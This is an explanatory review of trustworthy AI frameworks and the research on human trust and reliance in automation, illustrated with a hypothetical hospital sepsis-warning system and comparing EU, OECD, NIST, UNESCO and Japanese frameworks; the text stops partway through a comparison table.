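# Trustworthy AI frameworks: what they share, what they leave undecided, and the research on trust behind them

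## Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and the frameworks

A trustworthy AI framework is a published document that lists the properties an AI system should have for people to have good reason to trust it. Governments, standards bodies, companies and research groups have issued many of them since about 2016. Most include technical robustness, transparency, fairness, privacy, human oversight and accountability. Some are a page of voluntary principles, while others are long checklists. The European Union has made part of their content law.

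Research on trust predates these frameworks. Since at least the 1980s, psychologists and engineers have studied why operators rely too much on automatic equipment or refuse to use it, and management researchers have studied trust between people at work. Both groups had to distinguish several things that people ordinarily call "trust".

### A sepsis warning on a hospital ward

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that associates each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. Suppose a hospital has bought a system to catch sepsis early. Every fifteen minutes, the software reads each patient's electronic record (age, vital signs, laboratory results, medication) and computes a risk score from 0 to 100. When the score passes 60, a warning appears on the nurse's screen,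 and the hospital's protocol requires a blood sample and a call to the doctor.

Trust is an attitude, the nurse's expectation that these warnings will help with patient care when the nurse cannot be sure what is wrong and a mistake would do serious harm. Trustworthiness belongs to the system and to the people who built, sold and maintain it. It consists of the properties that would justify the nurse's trust, such as a good record of catching real cases and a manufacturer that reports failures. Reliance is what the nurse does in response to the system, such as drawing blood because a warning appeared or skipping a check because none did. The review *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) notes that philosophers and psychologists agree on the distinction between trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property.

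In a well-run ward, trust, trustworthiness and reliance would go together, but often one is present without the others. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia and was sure it was wrong. By her account, overriding it required a doctor's approval, and she could have faced discipline if she had misjudged the case. She drew the blood, and the test came back negative. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, relayed this story from the Wall Street Journal, along with the hospital's reply that it recommends such protocols but does not require them. On either account of the rules, Beebe relied on the alert without trusting it.

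Time pressure can have the same effect without any rule. At four in the morning, with a dozen patients and no chance to examine the one the system has just flagged, the nurse in the invented hospital may follow a warning that seems doubtful because forming an independent opinion would take too long. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) describe a similar case between colleagues in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. An employee cooperates with a distrusted co-worker because a powerful manager would punish any harm the co-worker did, and an observer would take this cooperation for trust.

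Lack of time can also prevent reliance. Lee and See note in *Trust in automation* (2004) that operators sometimes trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. A nurse in the middle of a resuscitation may believe a warning about the patient next door but not act on it for twenty minutes.

Misplaced trust in a system is harder to spot from the ward, because nothing looks wrong. Hundreds of US hospitals use a sepsis model from Epic, a company that makes health-record software. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* summarises earlier research on the first version, which found that among admitted patients the model flagged one in three of those who had sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%), and that about one in eight of its alerts was right (a positive predictive value of 12%). A nurse who took the absence of an alert as reassurance would have had no warning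 for the other two thirds of patients with sepsis. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that Epic disputes the overall picture, pointing to studies in which the model improved outcomes, and has since released a second version.

The same article describes a case that is hard to classify. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, refused an order to give intravenous fluids to a woman whom the hospital's system had flagged for sepsis. She had a dialysis catheter, and he feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs. A doctor intervened and ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. The article does not settle whether the woman had sepsis, but that hardly mattered to Hart's decision, because the protocol's treatment could have been wrong for her even if the alert was correct. Mayer and colleagues insist that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete unless it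 specifies what they are trusted to do. So a nurse may reasonably trust software to notice an infection without trusting the procedure that it sets off.

Nobody knows with much confidence how common each mismatch is. In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 nurses at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, and sorted them into a group that tended to over-trust AI (26.8%), a group with balanced trust (41.0%) and a group that resisted it (32.2%). The data don't fully support these labels, since calling a nurse over-trusting requires knowing how often the alerts were right. The researchers had no logs of alerts or overrides, and formed the groups from answers about alert fatigue, moral distress, workload, sleep, resilience and team climate.

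### Two definitions and the sequence that joins them

Researchers on trust in AI take their definitions mostly from two papers, according to *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024). One is a review by Lee and See, who define trust as the attitude that an agent "will help achieve" a person's goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a piece of automation.

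The other is Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's paper on trust between people in organisations. They define trust as a "willingness to be vulnerable" to another party's actions, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster. The truster must also perceive the other party as acting with a will, a restriction that matters when the definition is applied to machines. In their example, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Philosophers still dispute whether software is more like a colleague or the weather.

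*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) finds vulnerability in definitions of trust from several disciplines, including economics, where trust tends to mean a calculated risk. But the two definitions can still give different answers about the same nurse on the ward. A nurse who thinks well of the system but will not act on a warning before examining the patient trusts the system by Lee and See's definition. The nurse does not trust it, or not yet, by the definition of Mayer and colleagues, because the nurse is not willing to be exposed to its mistakes.

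Lee and See use a scheme from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein to reconcile the definitions. In this scheme, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes lead to intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour as far as circumstances allow. For example, the nurse may believe that the system caught the last four cases on the ward before anyone else noticed. That belief and others like it give the nurse a favourable attitude to the warnings, which leads to an intention to draw blood at once when the next one comes. When it does, the nurse draws the blood unless an emergency prevents it, such as the other patient's heart stopping.

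Trust is the attitude in this sequence under Lee and See's definition and the intention under Mayer and colleagues', while reliance is the behaviour at the end. Trustworthiness is outside the sequence because it is a fact about the system and its makers. It can affect what the nurse does only through the nurse's beliefs, which may be false or years out of date.

The fit is good but not perfect. Mayer and colleagues call the willingness an "attitude" at one point, so its classification as an intention comes partly from later readers. They do separate willingness firmly from action, since a person runs a risk only by acting on that willingness.

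Both papers also explain how a person moves from the attitude to the intention, and they agree more than their wording suggests. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, people compare their trust with the risk they perceive in the situation and go ahead if the trust is greater. In that of Wisniewski and colleagues, people compare how things are likely to go with the system's help and without it. Someone can therefore judge the system correctly and still make the wrong decision about using it. For example, a newly qualified nurse may judge the system quite accurately as mediocre but still follow it when he or she should not, because he or she has too little confidence in his or her own ability to recognise a sick patient.

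Wisniewski and colleagues would keep the word "trust" for the intention and call the attitude "perceived trustworthiness". Lee and See have the better reason for using "trust" for the attitude. Workload, self-confidence and awareness of the situation all affect what operators intend and do, so a researcher who defines trust as an intention or an action will mistake the effects of a busy shift for effects of trust. The distinction also matters for measurement, because a questionnaire about how far nurses trust the system measures the attitude, while a log of accepted and dismissed warnings measures reliance. For that reason, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats reliance as a separate construct, judged case by case by whether the user was right to take the advice.

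### What a framework is, and its four levels

Frameworks address trustworthiness. Their writers can ask a manufacturer to test the software or a hospital to name a person in charge of it, but they cannot prescribe what a nurse feels about a warning. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) cites 2018 guidelines from IBM and 2019 guidelines from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a panel appointed by the European Commission. Official standards bodies also write frameworks, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Academic researchers draw on both these frameworks and research on trust. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, found definitions from NIST and ISO in use alongside the model of Mayer and colleagues.

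A framework's requirements can be very general or very specific, and most fit into one of four levels. The sepsis system provides an example of each, with invented figures.

| Level | What it states | For the sepsis system |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | A value or aim | The system should be reliable and should not harm patients. |
| Requirement | Something that someone must do or show | The hospital must test the system on its own patients before using it, and every year after that. |
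| Metric | A quantity to measure | The share of sepsis cases that the system flags, and the share of its warnings that are correct. |
| Threshold | The value that the metric must reach | The system must flag at least 80% of cases, and at least one warning in three must be correct. |

Published frameworks do not keep to this vocabulary. The European guidelines of 2019 call the items on their main list "requirements", and the US framework of 2023 calls its items "characteristics", though many of these items are as broad as principles. "Dimension" is a neutral word for an item on any of these lists.

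Each step down the table requires a decision that the level above does not settle. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. The system flags 40 of them and raises false alarms for 95 of the other 950. It meets the threshold for cases caught, at 80%, but fails the threshold for correct warnings, because only 40 of its 135 warnings (about 30%) are correct. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise that the product catches four cases in five and raises no alarm for 90% of patients without sepsis, even though nurses would find that seven warnings in ten were false.

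Something close to this has happened with the second version of Epic's model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and reports an area under the curve of between 0.82 and 0.92. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model does well by this measure, but the study also found a low share of correct alerts, a heavy burden of alerts on staff and large differences between institutions. It recommends that each hospital test the model locally. Someone who had only the principle "the system should be reliable" could use these results to argue for or against the model.

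### From research on automation to law

The engineer Thomas Sheridan argued in 1975, and again with a colleague in 1984, that trust might govern how people deal with automation, as it governs how they deal with each other. Bonnie Muir and others studied the idea in the laboratory in the later 1980s. The paper by Mayer and colleagues came from a separate field in 1995, and Lee and See brought the two lines of work together in 2004.

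Organizations began publishing principles for AI in large numbers in 2016. The engineers' association IEEE released a first draft of its *Ethically Aligned Design* that December, and a conference at Asilomar in California produced 23 principles the following month. Google and IBM published theirs in 2018. The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the European expert group released in April 2019, probably did more than any other document to make "trustworthy" the usual adjective. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and like the European guidelines, it is voluntary.

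The European Union then moved from guidance to law. The Commission proposed an AI Act in 2021, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its obligations taking effect in stages. An amending regulation published in July 2026 postponed several of these obligations (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). According to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for high-risk systems now begin to apply on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. A sepsis-warning system sold as a medical device would most likely fall under the 2028 date.

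One reason for the postponement was a lack of standards. Under the Act, the authorities presume that a high-risk system complies with a legal requirement if it conforms to the matching "harmonised standard", a technical document whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for these documents in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported that the first, EN 18286:2026, came out in October 2026. It covers the AI provider's quality management system. The others were still in development that month, so the maker of a sepsis system could not yet look up in a harmonised standard how many cases the system has to catch.

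## What research on automation found about trust

Nurses can misuse a sepsis system that catches most cases if they follow its false alarms and dismiss its correct warnings. Pilots, sailors and factory workers had this problem with automation long before nurses did. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automatic navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators did the opposite and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Psychologists and engineers wanted to know what information people base their trust on, how closely that trust matches what the machine can do, and how much it affects whether they use the machine.

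### Performance, process and purpose

In their 2004 review, Lee and See sort the information behind trust into three kinds, which they call its bases. John Lee and the psychologist Neville Moray had proposed these bases for automation in 1992. Lee and See match them with the three qualities that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman say make one person seem trustworthy to another.

| Trust in a person (Mayer and colleagues) | Trust in automation (Lee and See) | What a nurse might know about the sepsis system |
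|---|---|---|
| Ability: skill at the task in question | Performance: what the automation does | It flagged the last four cases on the ward before anyone else noticed. |
| Integrity: keeping to principles that the truster accepts | Process: how the automation works | The score rises with heart rate, which drugs called beta blockers hold down. |
| Benevolence: meaning well by the truster | Purpose: why its designers built it | The manufacturer designed it for adults on general wards. |

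Ability and performance match closely, since a nurse can count a computer's successes as easily as a colleague's. The match is loosest for benevolence, because software does not wish the nurse well or ill. Lee and See answer that automation embodies its designers' intentions. This in effect makes benevolence a question about the manufacturer. They add that people may attribute motives to a machine anyway, especially if it talks.

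People also infer one kind of information from another. Someone who has watched the system succeed will tend to assume that its method is sound, and someone who knows the method can estimate where it will succeed. Trust based on only one of these is fragile. Suppose a nurse knows only that the system has a good record, and then it misses a patient who nearly dies. The nurse has no other reason to trust the warnings and may stop trusting them altogether. A colleague who knows the system uses heart rate can attribute the miss to the patient's beta blockers, and will go on trusting the system for patients who don't take them. Lee and See base this point on research on trust between people. In some of that work, on close relationships, trust in a partner's motives was more resilient than trust in the partner's reliability alone. The same seems plausible for trust in machines, but that research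 did not test it.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and the machine's capabilities. If the sepsis system catches 80% of cases, a nurse who expects it to catch nearly all of them overtrusts it, and one who expects it to catch half distrusts it.

Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when a system's capability changes. Suppose an update raises the share of correct warnings from 30% to 60%, and the nurse's trust barely changes. The nurse's trust has poor resolution, even if it was well calibrated before the update.

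A nurse can also trust every part of the system equally when the parts deserve different amounts of trust. Lee and See call the ability to tell the parts apart functional specificity. If the same software detects sepsis well but is poor at predicting who will need intensive care, a nurse with high functional specificity will act on its sepsis warnings and ignore its intensive care predictions. Temporal specificity is the same ability applied to changes over time. If the hospital's laboratory has fewer staff at night, the software may be working from blood results that are six hours old, and a nurse with high temporal specificity will trust it less at four in the morning than at noon.

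Because of these distinctions, Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than more trust. They suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better if people can understand it well enough to know when to use it. They had no experiment that measured this trade-off, and they listed it as a question for research.

### Operators at a simulated milk plant

In 1987 Bonnie Muir proposed that people come to trust machines much as they come to trust each other. Research on couples suggested that partners first find each other's behaviour predictable, then see each other as dependable people, and finally have faith in how the other will act in new situations. Muir expected operators to go through the same stages with a machine. Much of the early evidence on trust in automation comes from students operating a simulated milk pasteurisation plant.

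Muir and Moray tested this in experiments published in 1996. Jieun Lee (2020), who rebuilt their simulation for *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, describes how it worked. A pump moved raw milk from a vat to a heater. Milk that left the heater below 70°C went back to the vat, and milk above 85°C burned and was wasted. The operator had to pasteurise as much milk as possible, and could leave the pump on automatic or type in flow rates by hand. The researchers varied how well the pump's controls and display worked, and after each session the operators rated their trust in it.

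These ratings depended mostly on how competent the pump seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered them, even when it did not affect milk output. A small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large constant one, which operators could learn to correct for. Distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component but not to separate components, so the operators showed some functional specificity. The more they trusted the automation, the less they monitored it, which gave them fewer chances to discover misplaced trust.

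The stages, however, did not appear in the expected order. Faith was the best predictor of trust at the start, then dependability, and finally predictability. Lee and See attribute this to the information operators had at each point. The operators read a description of the automation's purpose before the first session and saw how it behaved only later. On this view, there are no fixed stages, and people use whichever basis of trust they have information about.

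John Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which Moray supervised, reported four more experiments on a simulated pasteurisation plant. Lee and Moray published the best-known results in papers in 1992 and 1994. In one experiment, the effect of a fault on trust was spread over several trials. Lee and See describe this pattern with a first-order differential equation, in which trust moves towards its new level at a speed proportional to the distance left. For example, suppose a fault would eventually lower a nurse's trust from 80 to 40 on a scale of 100, and half of the remaining distance disappears with each shift. Trust would be 60 after one shift, 50 after two and 45 after three. The speed of this adjustment is a measure of temporal specificity. Recovery was also gradual, and in Lee and Moray's experiment trust did not fully return to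 its old level.

Another experiment examined what makes an operator switch from manual to automatic control. Trust alone did not fully explain it. Operators tended to use the automatic controllers when their trust was high and their confidence in their own manual control was low, and to use manual control when the reverse was true. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's standing bias for or against automation accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much they used the three controllers. A further experiment with different faults produced similar results, and showed that these biases were related to the operators' general attitudes to automation.

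Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. Lee and See cite an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which participants had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied their own behaviour and so performed exactly as well as they did. In a study of a car navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in one they did not. An experienced nurse on a familiar ward may likewise lose more trust in an alarm after a false alarm than a newcomer would, and with better reason.

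Jieun Lee's replication gives reason not to treat the old results as laws, and the order of the stages was probably never a stable finding. Twelve male students at a Japanese university operated the rebuilt plant, and dependability was the best predictor of their trust throughout, so faith did not come first. A driving simulator study and a second pasteurisation study with engineering students also pointed to dependability, although in the latter faith took over at the stage when participants felt they understood all the machinery. The students used automatic control more than Muir and Moray's operators had. Jieun Lee attributes this to three decades of living with automation, which is reasonable, but the participants also came from a different country, and both studies were small.

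### Misuse, disuse and complacency

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the field much of its vocabulary. They called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". They used "abuse" for cases where designers automate a job and managers introduce the equipment without regard for the people who must work with it. An example would be a hospital that installs sepsis software and leaves nurses to clear hundreds of warnings. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so when a nurse ignores alerts, the fault may lie with the software's designers or the managers who introduced it.

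False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who forget how rare the event is. In the invented hospital, where 50 patients in 1,000 developed sepsis, about 30% of the software's warnings were correct. On a ward where only 10 in 1,000 develop it, the same software would still flag 80% of the cases (8 patients) and raise a false alarm for 10% of the other patients (99). Only 8 of its 107 warnings, or about one in thirteen, would be correct. A nurse who transferred there with trust calibrated to the earlier 30% would trust the warnings far too much.

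Nurses respond to such alarms in two ways, which Meyer (2001) distinguishes. They act because a warning appears, or they hold back because none does. Frequent false alarms make people slower to act on warnings, while missed cases make them less willing to assume all is well when there is no warning. In an experiment that Lee and See report, false alarms slowed people's responses, but not when gossip understated the rate of false alarms.

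Lee and See conclude that there is no single level of reliability below which trust in automation falls steeply, though such a threshold would help anyone writing a standard. Estimates range from 90% down to 60%, depending on the system and the setting. Trust also depends on when failures happen, what consequences they have, and what people expect. Someone who expects a perfect machine may give up on a good one after its first mistake.

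Misuse is harder to study because it often consists of doing nothing. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored for malfunctions and sometimes missed them. When watching the automation was their only task, participants caught its failures very efficiently. When they also had to steer and manage fuel, and the automation was highly reliable, they missed many more. Later experiments found the same pattern in experienced pilots and with rarer failures. In a related experiment, participants became substantially better at detecting later failures after taking over the monitoring for ten minutes.

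This is usually called complacency, but Moray has questioned whether it is always a fault. A nurse with twelve patients cannot check everything, and it may be best to spend little time on a machine that seldom fails, even though the nurse will miss some failures. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove overtrust unless one also knows what else the person was doing and how likely the failure was.

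Complacent attitudes also don't reliably lead to complacent behaviour. In *Individual Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, Singh and colleagues (1993) gave similar flight tasks to 24 people who were not pilots. A questionnaire measured their potential for complacency, which broadly means how readily they trust automation. Among participants whose automation had constant reliability, those with high scores detected 53.4% of its failures, while those with low scores detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine. Studies of trust between people offer some support. They found that trusting people are no more gullible than others, and one found them better at predicting who would prove trustworthy. The experiment by Singh and colleagues was small, so the size of the gap may be partly due to chance. But the result is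 a good reason not to use such a questionnaire to decide which nurses can safely work with alerts.

### Trust before any experience

The milk plant experiments followed people who used a system for hours, but a nurse's trust in a system begins before the first use. Hoff and Bashir's 2015 review of studies published between 2002 and 2013, as summarised by Jieun Lee, divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, and it varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on current conditions such as workload, risk, mood and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from what people know about the system before they use it, such as the product's reputation, and what they learn by using it.

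So a nurse who likes gadgets, has heard good reports from another hospital and is having a frantic night may already trust the sepsis system considerably before it issues its first warning. The model is a useful list of things to check when two groups of nurses react differently to the same software. It does not predict how the layers combine when some encourage trust and others discourage it, and an experiment with a robot shows why that matters.

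In an experiment that Robinette and colleagues published in 2016, a robot led each participant to a meeting room, and did the job badly for half of them. Then smoke filled the corridor and an alarm sounded. The robot pointed towards an exit that the participants had not used, although they could have left the way they came in. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had just seen it fail. The pressure of the emergency and the assumption that an emergency robot must know the way out seem to have outweighed what they had learned minutes earlier. It is less certain that they trusted the robot, because some may have felt safe following it if they suspected that the fire was staged or assumed that no university would let them come to harm.

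### Measuring trust and reliance

The robot experiment recorded only what people did. Researchers usually measure trust itself with questionnaires. In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published what is probably the best-known questionnaire on trust in automation. They collected words that people associate with trust and distrust, had participants rate how closely the words were related, and turned the resulting groups into twelve statements. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, for example that the system is dependable or that they are suspicious of its intent. A hospital's nurses could complete the questionnaire in a few minutes, but as with the survey of Romanian nurses, the answers could not show whether anyone trusted the software too much.

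To find that out, a researcher has to compare people's decisions with the correct answers. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) have participants decide alone, then show them the AI's advice and let them decide again. They count only the cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. The more obvious method, counting how often someone follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice, gives people credit for advice they did not need, they argue. If the nurse already thinks a patient has sepsis and the software agrees, the nurse's decision doesn't show whether the nurse relied on the software.

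Suppose a nurse and the sepsis software separately judge the same 100 patients. The nurse is right on 70 of them and the software on 80. The nurse then sees the software's answers and makes a final decision on each patient.

| Who was right at first | Patients | Final decision correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 |
| Only the software | 20 | 15 |
| Only the nurse | 10 | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 |
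| Total | 100 | 79 |

Schemmer and colleagues compute two ratios from the middle rows. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when only the AI was right, here 15 out of 20, or 0.75. Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps their own answer when only they were right, here 4 out of 10, or 0.40. A nurse who always chose correctly would score 1 on both ratios and get 90 patients right.

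The actual nurse gets 79 right, nine more than without the software but one fewer than the software alone. The nurse switched in most of the disagreements, which corrected 15 wrong answers and introduced 6. Schemmer and colleagues adopt a definition under which reliance is appropriate only if the pair does better than either could alone, so this nurse's reliance narrowly falls short. The nurse missed 5 corrections by not switching, so to beat the software, he or she would have to hold firm in at least 6 of the 10 cases where only the nurse was right at first, instead of 4.

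Doing better than the software alone gets harder as the software improves. A better version might be right about 95 patients, with 27 cases where only the software is right and 2 where only the nurse is. Even a nurse who holds firm in those 2 cases must switch in at least 26 of the 27 to beat the software. A nurse who switched and held firm at the same rates as before would get about 89 right, ten more than with the earlier version but further behind the software.

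The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but a missed case of sepsis is usually far worse than an unnecessary blood test. It also assumes that the nurse could in principle tell good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues point out that this is possible only when the AI's errors follow some pattern. If the errors are random, the best policy is always to follow whichever is right more often, the nurse or the AI.

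In their own experiment, 200 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In the group that received advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was about 30% and relative self-reliance about 72%. People mostly stuck to their first answer whether or not they should have. The advice came from a model with 86% accuracy, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, and they didn't tell participants how accurate it was. Choosing the reviews this way let the researchers observe many reactions to bad advice, but it also means that a participant who trusted the model as much as its usual accuracy justified would have looked too trusting.

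In the other group, which also saw explanations, relative AI reliance was about nine percentage points higher, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Average trust, measured by questionnaire, was almost identical in the two groups, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale. A researcher who used only the questionnaire would have concluded that nothing had changed, so reported trust and behaviour need to be measured separately. Using two ratios for reliance can also reveal a trade-off that a single score would hide. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance.

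Hospitals would find these ratios hard to calculate from their records. A warning usually arrives before the nurse has written down an opinion, so the log shows that the nurse accepted it but not what they would have done without it. Researchers also define the terms differently. Suppose the nurse and the software both miss an infection, and the nurse then looks again and finds it. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, one scheme counts this as appropriate reliance, another as "beneficial under-reliance", and a third leaves it out. Two studies can therefore report different rates of appropriate reliance for identical behaviour.

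### Experiments with current AI systems

Recent experiments confirm that attitudes only partly predict behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they would rely more on an AI system did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in what they did. This is much less than in John Lee's milk plant, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because Lee tracked the same operators over many trials and included their self-confidence and biases, while the newer study compared people with one another. It also found that participants who used the underlying evidence more reported relying less on the AI, as one would expect if they were checking its answers.

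Overreliance on wrong advice remains common. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) received AI advice drawn from more than one kind of data. They overrode wrong advice in only 40.0% of cases when it came without an explanation and 37.7% when it came with a written one, a difference small enough to be chance. Yet explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another.

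The paper warns against reading this as better judgement. Suppose advice is right in 80 cases out of 100, and something makes people follow all advice, right or wrong, five percentage points more often. They gain four correct decisions and lose one, so their score for appropriate reliance goes up by three points although they are no better at spotting errors. Anyone who evaluates a hospital system should therefore ask for separate results for cases where the advice was wrong.

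Written language may make this problem worse. Lee and See collected evidence that trust depends partly on superficial features, such as cool colours on a website or a formal photograph beside an article. They also warned that a computer with conversational speech could create false expectations. A language model can produce a fluent justification for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites experiments in which people tended to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic.

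People are also less likely to examine an AI's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion, according to research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026). Schemmer and colleagues' ratios cannot detect this because they exclude every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. In the example of 100 patients, the ten that both the nurse and the AI got wrong could include some of the most dangerous cases on the ward, since nobody has a reason to look again when the nurse is confident and the score is reassuring. The same paper studies personal and moral advice, where there may be no single correct answer. The ratios are meaningless for such advice, and a researcher can measure only how much people rely on the AI, not whether they should.

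Some of the older findings may not transfer as well to language models. Muir and Moray's operators coped with a large fault as long as it was constant, and they could distrust one component while trusting another. A language model that answers questions about drug doses and drafts discharge letters has no visible components, and its mistakes may not recur in a form that users can learn. In the milk plant, distrust did spread between the functions of a single component, so one bad letter might make a nurse doubt the model's answers about doses too. That is a guess based on a very different machine and would need to be tested in an experiment.

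AI agents carry out tasks instead of giving advice, so the milk plant is a closer model for them than the hotel reviews. Lee and See note that people can watch an advisory system without relying on it, but they have to give control to a system that carries out tasks before they can see how it performs. When operators switched the pump to manual, they could no longer see whether the automation had improved, which may be one reason their trust never fully recovered. Suppose the invented hospital replaced its warnings with an agent that ordered blood tests and started antibiotics on its own. If the staff switched it off after one serious error, they would not find out whether the manufacturer had fixed the fault. If they left it on and came to trust it, they would probably check its orders less and less.

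## What the main frameworks list and how far they agree

Nurses decide whether to trust a sepsis system from what they know about its performance, method and purpose. Trustworthy AI frameworks list the properties such a system should have. The European expert group started from fundamental rights, the OECD from economic policy, and NIST largely from engineering standards. Their lists still look much alike, and researchers who have compared dozens or hundreds of such documents keep finding the same few items near the top. This similarity is good evidence that the writers agree only if they mean the same things by the same words. If they copied from each other, it is not good evidence that the lists are right.

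### What each framework contains

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which its expert group wrote, have three layers. At the top are three components: trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, both technically and in its social setting. Next come four ethical principles, which the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* gives as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and "explicability", or openness to explanation. Seven requirements then turn the principles into things a developer can work on:

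- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and supervise the system.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, and has a fallback plan.
- Privacy and data governance: the developer protects personal data and controls the quality of data and access to it.
- Transparency: people can trace what the system did, get an explanation suited to them, and know that they are dealing with a machine.
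- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to disabled people, and its developers involve those it affects.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits everyone, including future generations, and its developers consider other living beings.
- Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people can obtain redress.

In *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) connect the principles to a similar list of requirements. Oversight follows from respect for autonomy, and transparency from explicability. Robustness, privacy and accountability follow from the prevention of harm.

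The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted its own principles six weeks after the European group. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first AI standard agreed between governments. The five principles cover inclusive and sustainable growth; human rights and the rule of law, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The Recommendation also makes five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and preparing workers for change. The text is politically but not legally binding on members. Its preamble expresses a commercial hope, that trustworthiness will become "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace".

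The US framework is closer to an engineer's view. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter that defines trustworthiness, lists seven characteristics. A system should be "valid and reliable", safe, "secure and resilient", "accountable and transparent", "explainable and interpretable", protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias kept under control. NIST calls "valid and reliable" a necessary condition and draws it as the base for the others. A system is valid if there is objective evidence that it meets the requirements of a specific use, and reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Sepsis software that missed two thirds of cases would lack this base even if it explained every score, protected every record and treated all groups alike.

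NIST adds that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", but that the seven characteristics rarely all apply in every setting. So a hospital, for example, has to decide which ones apply before it can identify the weakest. NIST leaves that decision to the hospital, along with the choice of metrics and thresholds.

Three other documents differ in emphasis. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. Its ten principles include proportionality, sustainability, and public awareness and literacy. Japan's government published its *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* in 2019. The seven principles are human-centricity, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and one that combines fairness, accountability and transparency. ISO/IEC TR 24028, a 2020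 technical report from two international standards bodies, surveys ways to achieve qualities such as reliability, accuracy, security, privacy and explainability. It doesn't list requirements or set levels to reach, so the table below leaves it out.

In the table, "none" means that no item on the list covers the dimension by name, though the text may still mention it.

| Dimension | EU group, 2019 | OECD, 2024 text | NIST, 2023 | UNESCO, 2021 | Japan, 2019 |
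|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | Part of robustness | None | One item, the base for the rest | None | None |
| Safety and security | Part of robustness | One item, with robustness | Two items | One item | One item |
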